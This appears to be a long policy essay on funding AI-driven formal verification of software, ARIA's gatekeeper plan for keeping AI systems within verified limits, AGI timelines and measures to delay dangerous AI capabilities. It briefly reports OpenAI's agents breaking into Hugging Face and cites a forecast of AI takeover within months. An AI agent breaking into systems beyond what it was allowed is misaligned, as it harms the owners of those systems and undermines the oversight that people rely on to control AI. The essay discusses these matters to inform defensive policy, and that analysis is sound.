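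The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers legally responsible for the security of connected products they sell in the EU, including fixing vulnerabilities after the sale. Under the adopted text, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting from September 2026 and meet the main duties from December 2027. The act does not require formal proofs, but it gives vendors more reason to pay for them by shifting some of the cost of insecure software from users to vendors. The main duties do not apply to products already on the market by December 2027 unless they are substantially modified. A water company could therefore keep running an old controller for years without its maker having to meet the new standard.

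## Who pays for AI verification and whether money changes the order

Together, the users of a shared library would gain more from a proof of correctness than it costs, but a single user rarely gains enough to pay for one. Venture capitalists have instead provided most of the money for AI verification, mostly to companies that started with mathematics.

### Where the money has gone

Harmonic raised three rounds of funding to build an AI for mathematics. Sacra's *Harmonic* lists the first two, and Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* describes the third. Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) reports that Nvidia later joined the third round.

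Axiom changed its pitch between funding rounds. In October 2025 it was building an "AI mathematician" (SiliconANGLE, *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics*, 2025). Five months later it was raising money to make AI-written code safe (SiliconANGLE, *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe*, 2026).

Theorem, Anthropic's partner in the study of 123 libraries, worked on software from the start. VentureBeat reported that it had four employees when it announced its first funding round. Pramaana Labs checks AI answers against the rules of fields such as tax and medicine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026). Math Inc. turns mathematics and software into formal proofs. The only figure for its funding comes from a database entry, VCBacked's *Math*.

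| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | September 2024 | $75 million | Mathematics |
| Harmonic | July 2025 | $100 million | Mathematics |
| Harmonic | November 2025 | $120 million | Mathematics |
| Axiom | October 2025 | $64 million | Mathematics |
| Axiom | March 2026 | $200 million | AI-written code |
| Math Inc. | March 2026 | $15 million | Mathematics and software |
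| Theorem | January 2026 | $6 million | Software |
| Pramaana Labs | June 2026 | $27 million | AI answers in regulated fields |
| Sequent | November 2026 | $2.2 million | Software, starting with cryptocurrency |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | Several years | £59 million | Critical software and physical systems |
| Four universities, from DARPA's TRACTOR program | July 2025 | $5 million | Translating C into Rust |
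| Internet Security Research Group, from Craig Newmark Philanthropies | February 2026 | $100,000 | Memory-safe software |

The companies in the table raised about $609 million. Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc. received $574 million, 70 times as much as Theorem and Sequent together. But money raised for mathematics can also pay for software verification. In October 2026 Harmonic extended its prover, Aristotle, to C programs and chip designs, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. Axiom has kept working on mathematics since it changed its pitch. In late November it announced Lean proofs of extended versions of the Riemann hypothesis, according to 凤凰网's *Axiom宣布证明扩展黎曼假设，并找到广义拉马努金-彼得松猜想新证明路径* (2026) ("Axiom announces a proof of the extended Riemann hypothesis and a new route to the generalized Ramanujan–Petersson conjecture").

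At $1.30 to the pound, the table totals about $690 million. That excludes DARPA's PROVERS program for verification tools and its expMath program for AI in mathematics, philanthropic funders such as the AI for Math Fund and Schmidt Sciences, nonprofits such as Atlas Computing, and large AI companies' internal spending on proofs. The OpenAI Foundation alone could change the total. It plans to commit up to billions of dollars to resilience against AI threats, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, although verification is only one of many things it could fund. If 5% of $1 billion went to verification, that would add $50 million.

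Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of it is for AI, but at that rate the four companies would spend $690 million in about eight hours.

Investors have also backed AI that finds flaws. Two months after leading Theorem's $6 million round, Khosla Ventures led a $40 million round for RunSybil, whose AI agents hack a customer's software to find its weaknesses (Goldman, 2026, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*). Two rounds are too few to show what investors prefer, and the companies may have been at different stages.

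### If AI companies build provers anyway

Comparing funding for AI verification with general AI spending can mislead, because general models now write many of the best proofs. A funder therefore has to ask how much sooner a prover would arrive with an extra grant.

Math Inc.'s record suggests that a specialist's lead may not last long. In *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, Dahme lists three projects that took the company's agent, Gauss, three weeks each. Gauss wrote 3,500 lines of formal proof in June 2025, 25,000 that September and 200,000 in February 2026. Dahme, whose firm invested in Math Inc., called the last project the largest result of its kind. Seven months later, Claude, a general-purpose model, wrote the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof was 65 times as long, though length is a crude measure because a worse prover may write longer proofs.

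General models also became good at proofs without anyone planning it. An engineer at Galois found it "very surprising" that Claude Code, a tool for ordinary programming, was so good at them. By May 2026 it could also write specifications. In a study that ScienceToStartup summarizes, it produced arguably valid ones for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, and 81.3% also passed a stricter automatic comparison. ARIA has already acted on this trend by cancelling an £18 million award for machine-learning research.

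Simple arithmetic shows why an extra dollar may do more elsewhere:

**time to finish = work left ÷ yearly spending**

Suppose reaching a certain level of proving ability takes another $600 million and companies spend $300 million a year. They would finish in 24 months. A funder who adds $2 million a year would save about five days. Now suppose defining a programming language mathematically takes another $10 million and current funding is $1 million a year. The work would take ten years, but the same extra $2 million a year would cut this to three years and four months.

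These figures are invented, and tripling the budget would probably not triple the speed, because few people can write such a definition. But even if the grant sped up the work by only 10%, it would save 11 months instead of five days.

### Definitions, upkeep and adoption

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod want hundreds of millions of dollars for the missing language definitions. Investors have already put that much into Harmonic and Axiom, but they can expect little return on a definition that everyone shares.

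ARIA has paid for some related groundwork and lists 22 projects on the mathematics of languages in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications and certificates. The intended output is a dissertation-length definition. This is basic research with no obvious customer, so it probably would have happened much more slowly without public money. It is also further from protecting anyone than a proof about existing software is.

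Philanthropic funding for putting safer software into use can be tiny compared with private investment. The Internet Security Research Group's Prossimo project moves memory-safe software into real systems. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) announced a $100,000 grant for this work, one two-thousandth of Axiom's second round. The grant is only one donor's contribution, but it is the fourth in four years, and maintainers can plan around continuing support.

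Governments might also pay for some adoption work. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls on Congress to fund security work by open-source developers, small businesses and operators of critical infrastructure, including local utilities. These groups are among the least likely to buy a proof themselves.

### The Great Refactor

The most detailed proposal for funding adoption is *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. It proposes a nonprofit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. The project would cost $100 million over five years, or $1 per line. The US government would pay $50 million to $75 million, and technology companies would pay $30 million to $40 million.

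In a talk on DARPA's TRACTOR program, Wallach (2026) described a flaw that translating C code into Rust can fix. A small C program copies a password into a space meant for eight characters. If someone types a much longer one, the extra characters overwrite the variable that records whether the password was correct, and the program lets them in. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust, and the Rust version handles the longer text safely. DARPA has six teams researching such translation, whereas IFP's nonprofit would apply the best available tools to important libraries and get people to use the translated versions.

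Its engineers would choose widely used libraries that have few maintainers but good tests. After translating a library, they would check that the new version behaves like the old one and help maintainers and Linux distributors switch. About 70% of the money would pay for staff, since IFP considers human review the bottleneck. It plans little research on translation tools because it expects general AI to solve some of the remaining problems anyway.

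IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at a cost of $4.8 million each, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix:

**savings = number of vulnerabilities × 70% × (0.5% × $4.8 million + $3,000)**

The part in brackets comes to $27,000. For the savings to reach $2 billion, the 100 million lines would need to contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly one per 950 lines. If attackers exploited only 0.05% of them, the savings would fall to $400 million, still four times the cost. The bigger uncertainty is how many users would install the new versions. If only 4% did, the original estimate would fall to $80 million, less than the project costs. IFP acknowledges that its plan does not solve the problem of slow updates.

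Anthropic's study with Theorem weakens part of the case for translating C into Rust, because it proved that parts of existing C libraries cannot crash, without rewriting their code. Rust still has an advantage in maintenance. When a programmer changes the code, Rust's compiler checks again for memory errors, whereas someone has to repair or replace a proof about machine code.

IFP still had to raise the $100 million for the project when IEEE Spectrum covered it. A daily.dev summary of the article lists fundraising and a shortage of Rust experts among the main challenges. According to the summary, translation is reliable only for programs of up to about 5,000 lines, with a person supervising.

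### The case for a large push on proving ability

The cyber resilience essay describes two bets for funders. The safer one is to verify widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, with a plan for getting people to use the results. The riskier one is to improve AI's proving ability enough to make verifying programs of more than a million lines feasible.

The riskier bet could also succeed for medium-sized programs. KVM, the part of Linux that separates customers on several large cloud services, has about 150,000 lines of code. By the essay's quadratic formula, a full proof would take 450 person-years with a tenfold speed-up, or 11 years for a team of 40. With a hundredfold speed-up, it would take 45 person-years, or less than 14 months for the same team. If cloud companies install the result quickly, better provers would provide protection a decade sooner.

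A verified browser is a less promising goal for such a push. By the same formula, verifying Chrome's 50 million lines within 7,500 person-years would require a speed-up of about 67,000 times. A funder with this goal should first find out whether the formula holds for programs that large, or look for ways to divide the browser into parts that can be verified separately.

A funder needs to pay for better provers, however valuable they are, only if AI companies won't produce them soon enough. Menlo Ventures, Axiom's lead investor, argues that better general models will never make code reliable because they produce plausible answers rather than proven ones. This is a good reason to use a proof checker, but it does not show that a specialist company has to build the prover, because a general model can send its proofs to the same checker, as Claude did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

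The case for outside money is stronger for shared tools. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind Prove2Me, says Claude's first attempts at that proof failed because it lacked such a tool. A university platform thus removed an obstacle that a leading AI company's model had not overcome alone. However, the Anthropic researcher running the project also helped design the platform, so Anthropic might have built something similar without the university. Anthropic also offers grants for scientific projects, which could include improvements to Lean and Mathlib.

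A push on general proving ability could help attackers as well, which is another reason to favor tools that mainly help people verify software.

### Customers who already pay

Kleppmann expects AI to create demand for verification. As AI writes more code, people will have less time to review it, and Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct. On this view, customers will also pay for specifications and upkeep, so funders can leave these to the market.

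Harmonic already sells a service of this kind. A customer can describe a property in plain English, such as "The response is never longer than the request", which would have ruled out Heartbleed. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle*, the AI turns the sentence into a theorem, and the service proves it again whenever the code changes. A translator that doesn't use AI converts the customer's C code into Lean. Harmonic has therefore paid for its own mathematical definition of at least part of C, but the translator is private, so it doesn't give everyone else a common definition.

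One of Theorem's customers had a 1,500-page specification and an old program that crashed and leaked memory. VentureBeat reports that Theorem reduced the specification to a few hundred lines that a computer could run, and used them to check 16,000 lines of new code. The customer put the new code into use without reading it. The new program also had to process data 100 times as fast as the old one, so the customer was paying for speed as well as safety.

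Sequent's first paying customer was the cryptocurrency exchange Curve. In July 2023, attackers used a compiler bug to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports that the person who accidentally introduced the bug later cofounded Sequent. Sequent's AI has now proved a limit on how much any user can take from depositors in one type of Curve's pools, and Curve can repeat the proof after each change.

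Curve has a strong reason to pay because a theft hurts its depositors and its business. A water company whose controller fails may bear only a small part of the harm. Curve also became a customer only after the theft, and verification bought after a disaster comes too late for the first victims.

Even investors see that commercial demand for verification is limited. Dahme compares Math Inc. with Cadence, which sells software for checking chip designs. Chipmakers have to verify a design because they can't correct a finished chip, but nothing comparable forces most software companies to verify their code. Dahme describes the hope that verification will become normal as the "central bet" and expects the strongest near-term demand to come from the public sector. One precedent is HACMS, a taxpayer-funded program that Dahme credits with leading to more than $100 million in later commercial contracts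 for its vendors.

### What a funder could measure

A funder could track progress by giving each new general model the same verification tasks with the same tools, and should also run specialist provers on those tasks at the same cost. If general models catch up with the provers within a few months each time, a grant for another prover will change little. Galois plans benchmarks of this kind to find out which tasks models get better at as they get bigger and which need new tools or training.

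On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote verified programs for 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on which of three proof languages they used, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Funders can wait if the next few models bring the lowest score up to the others, but if they don't, the lowest-scoring language may need better tools or more training data.

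Benchmarks leave out much of the work on real systems, so a funder should also record where projects get stuck. RAND, a research organization, is paying Galois and Math Inc. to try to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the Linux software that sets up encrypted connections. Galois' *High Voltage* describes how one team will use established tools in Rocq while the other uses newer ones in Lean. If the teams fail, they will document exactly what stopped them. If both spend most of their time searching for proofs, and newer models do not reduce that time, the case for funding better proving ability becomes stronger. If they spend it working out what C or Linux is supposed to do, defining that behavior is the better investment.

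Measuring how much funding increases adoption requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Suppose a funder finds 40 suitable libraries, chooses 20 at random and pays for help with specifications, maintenance and installation. A year later, most users run a verified version of 12 of the funded libraries and 10 of the unfunded ones. The funding appears to have added two libraries rather than 12, and with groups this small, that difference could be due to chance. If only one unfunded library had reached that level of adoption, commercial demand would clearly not be covering the work.

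## Research schedules set against AI timelines, and what delay buys

The value of a grant for specifications, upkeep or installation depends on how many years remain before the threat arrives. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has had to change its plans because AI advanced faster than its managers expected. Others have tried to gain time by holding back dangerous capabilities.

### The gatekeeper plan of 2024

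ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) committed £59 million over four years to prototyping a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps other AI systems within agreed limits. For a power grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Adapted frontier models help engineers build a mathematical model of the grid and state how much risk is acceptable. People audit both.
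2. A training process produces a neural network that controls the grid and is easier than usual to verify.
3. Another adapted model searches for a proof that the chance of breaking the limits stays below a set figure, and a small verified program checks the proof.
4. If verification of the main controller fails, a backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over.

ARIA wanted a demonstration by the end of the programme in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Balancing Britain's grid, for example, cost £7 billion in 2022/23.

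Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped such a demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The argument rests on a simple game between two rivals. Each chooses between this safe path and ordinary AI, and the choice depends on how long the safe path takes and how much money it earns along the way. With future income discounted at 5.33% a year, and a safe path that takes T years:

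**share of AI's value kept = 1 − (1 − share earned during those years) × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.0533ᵀ)**

ARIA's plan gives the inputs in the table and the 66%. The other two results follow from the same formula.

| View of the safe path | Years of research | Value earned meanwhile | Value kept overall | What the rivals do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common view in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Neither wants to cooperate |
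| Common view after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Each prefers to cooperate if the other does |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 17% | 66% | Each prefers to cooperate if the other does |

A prisoner's dilemma lies between these cases: both rivals would gain from cooperating, but each does better by breaking the agreement. The rivals can also face this dilemma if they think ordinary AI is unlikely to cause a disaster, however quick the safe path is.

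Even the most hopeful row needs ten years, which from 2024 means 2034.

### What ARIA changed

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the £18 million machine-learning award, nearly a third of the budget, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in an ARIA interview that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants anyway, because a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable. Dalrymple expected general models to soon gain many of the necessary abilities "by default".

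The money went to an open-source toolkit in which AI agents can store, check and combine models, specifications and proofs. By the reasoning of differential development, this was a good choice, because a toolkit for proofs helps attackers much less than the machine-learning work in the 2024 plan would have. That plan had required a secure site for the work because success would also have made AI substantially easier to misuse.

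ARIA then cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems, such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show companies a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed high-risk AI might never become openly available, which ARIA says progress in frontier AI has disproved. An attacker can avoid a gatekeeper around one company's model by downloading another model.

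Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In her May 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann concedes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has "become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with software. It ends in December 2027, and Ammann expects others to build the most important applications after that. Most of the protection will therefore come in 2028 or later, even if everything goes to plan.

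The new plan suits a shorter schedule, since software teams get feedback faster than grid operators do. But it loses some of the original's appeal. A verified firewall can keep an intruder out of a water plant but does not limit what an AI does with access the plant's owner has given it.

### Longer schedules for provable safety

Dalrymple's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, was even more ambitious. It would use AI systems close to AGI to build a detailed simulation of the world, train another AI inside it, and verify that this AI avoids catastrophes. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple (2022) suggested that the founding coalition might run this AI for decades while researchers worked on a fuller solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want.

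*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explained the plan at length in April 2023, and Dalrymple proofread it. One reader guessed that the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6. A later reviewer of the paper complained that two years had passed without a public prototype, not even a toy version based on Super Mario, and gave this as the main reason for not recommending such research to policymakers.

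When the guaranteed safe AI framework appeared in 2024, one of its authors thought that enough effort could put it into practice fairly soon, without any fundamentally new insight. That forecast gave no date, so it can't be checked. Since 2024, progress on proofs about software has been at least as fast as the optimists hoped, but there has been no comparable progress on the audited models of the world that the Open Agency Architecture depends on.

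### Forecasts of general AI

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind cofounder | "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the mental tasks of a typical person | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind cofounder | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
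| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces all of a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The first three rows come from Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* and OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration*, all from 2026. OpenAI's date is a target, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast.

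The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, abruptly changed its view in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone amounts to a 1.7-times speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo, had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

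In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already moved a related milestone more than a year closer in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. A water company can't use forecasts that shift this quickly to decide which year to plan for. METR's figure is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes how other forecasters reacted to the same evidence. Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, while many others remain skeptical.

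If Legg is right, minimal AGI will probably arrive by the month ARIA's programme ends, six years before the 2034 date in its original plan. Protections need not all be six years late, because AGI could bring them forward by writing specifications and building formal models. But strong hacking ability is already here, so the threat from hacking comes before AGI.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders time. Access through Project Glasswing began with large companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic extended it to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and about 150 more organizations were joining, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

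The head start lasted about five months, measured to when anyone could download a comparable model. Lambert (2026) judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level. GLM-5.3's weights came out around the beginning of September.

Defenders found flaws much faster than they repaired them. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, tracks the public ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures from Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

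| Findings | Early September 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 247 | 2,073 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In November, maintainers had reports of another 4,866 flaws that were not marked as fixed. At 15 fixes every two months, fixing them all would take more than 50 years.

Repairs must be happening faster than the ledger shows. It misses many of them, since Mozilla made 423 Firefox fixes in a single month, nearly twice the ledger's total. Anthropic also updates it irregularly. But manual review is still a bottleneck. By October 8, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and manually reviewed only about 6,000. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, and it offers a tool that lets maintainers scan their own code and sort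 the results.

This moves some of the work to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 Stenberg had analyzed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as minor vulnerabilities.

People disagree about how much harm the head start prevented. Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, because little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it. In one test, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox.

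So five months was not enough to make even a well-funded browser safe. An attacker would still have to lure people to the website, and Mozilla can update Firefox within days.

### Removing hacking from the training data

Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data bought less time. Measured in percentage points on the hacking test, the company gave up about a sixth of the improvement between versions:

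**points lost to filtering ÷ points gained without filtering = (90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%**

Points near the top of a test are usually harder to gain. An S-shaped scale like the one Epoch AI uses for ability accounts for this, and on that scale the loss is about 27% of the gain from one version to the next. If a new version takes six months, removing the data delayed Kimi's hacking ability by roughly four to seven weeks.

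The weights are public, so somebody else could train the model on the missing material. The skill and computing power required may deter amateurs but not a government. Because hacking skill comes from general skill with code, the next version may also regain the lost ability even if Moonshot filters its data again.

### Postponing the next model

Anthropic has also delayed the start of a model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the delay is mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

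The AI Futures Project's model implies that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and AI agents would keep improving algorithms and training methods in the meantime, and the delayed model can use those improvements from the start.

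A waiting period would restrict the research itself by requiring a company that has trained a new frontier model to wait before using it to develop more capable ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models lead to extremely capable AI, as Häggström supposes, six full waits would add 84 days. The actual delay may be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait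 delays superintelligence by 37 days.

The largest estimate of time gained is for a limit on computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies shift computing capacity from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check how they use it. The paper estimates that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would gain about a year.

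All these estimates come from the same group or its model, which had been badly wrong about the pace of progress just months earlier. The differences between the measures are probably more reliable than the estimates in days, because they follow from how much research each measure stops.

### How much of the gap each delay closes

Protection for the industrial controller in the timing example would arrive 13 months after the threat. The table shows how much of that gap each measure would close if it delayed the threat by the estimated time.

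| Measure | Estimated time gained | Share of a 13-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | Less than 1% |
| 14-day waiting period | 2–4 weeks | 4–7% |
| Removal of hacking data from Kimi, if a version takes six months | 4–7 weeks | 7–12% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2–5 months | 15–38% |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | About 5 months | About 38% |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About 12 months | About 92% |

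The rows measure different things, so they shouldn't be added together. A waiting period delays the most advanced AI everywhere, while a restricted release delays only attackers' access to a model that already exists.

Five months is long enough to produce proofs like those for the 123 libraries, liblzma and x86, which took between a few weeks and 70 days. Installing verified software can take much longer. Microsoft's verified parsers took two years to go into service, and installation on equipment that has to keep running may take as long. Defenders who begin the proofs only when a restricted release starts will have little of the five months left for installation.

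A general slowdown may also hold back provers. If today's AI can already prove what a defender needs, a one-year slowdown gives the defender a full extra year, because engineers can keep writing specifications and installing verified components. If the defender needs a much better prover, as for a whole browser, the slowdown may delay the proof by the same year and gain nothing. Slowing AI therefore helps most with small, well-understood components that their owners are slow to install.

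One country can delay only so long before its rivals catch up. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, which is less than the 13 months in the example. He also rejects stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. ARIA originally hoped to make that kind of cooperation attractive, but its new plan no longer relies on it.

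Delay also helps only if the time is used for the right work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time "to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies should use the additional time to put serious preventive controls in place, which still seemed to be missing. Anthropic is using its six weeks to work on its own security and alignment. Better protection for its weights could keep thieves from getting a dangerous model for much longer than six weeks, but it does not help a water company install verified software.
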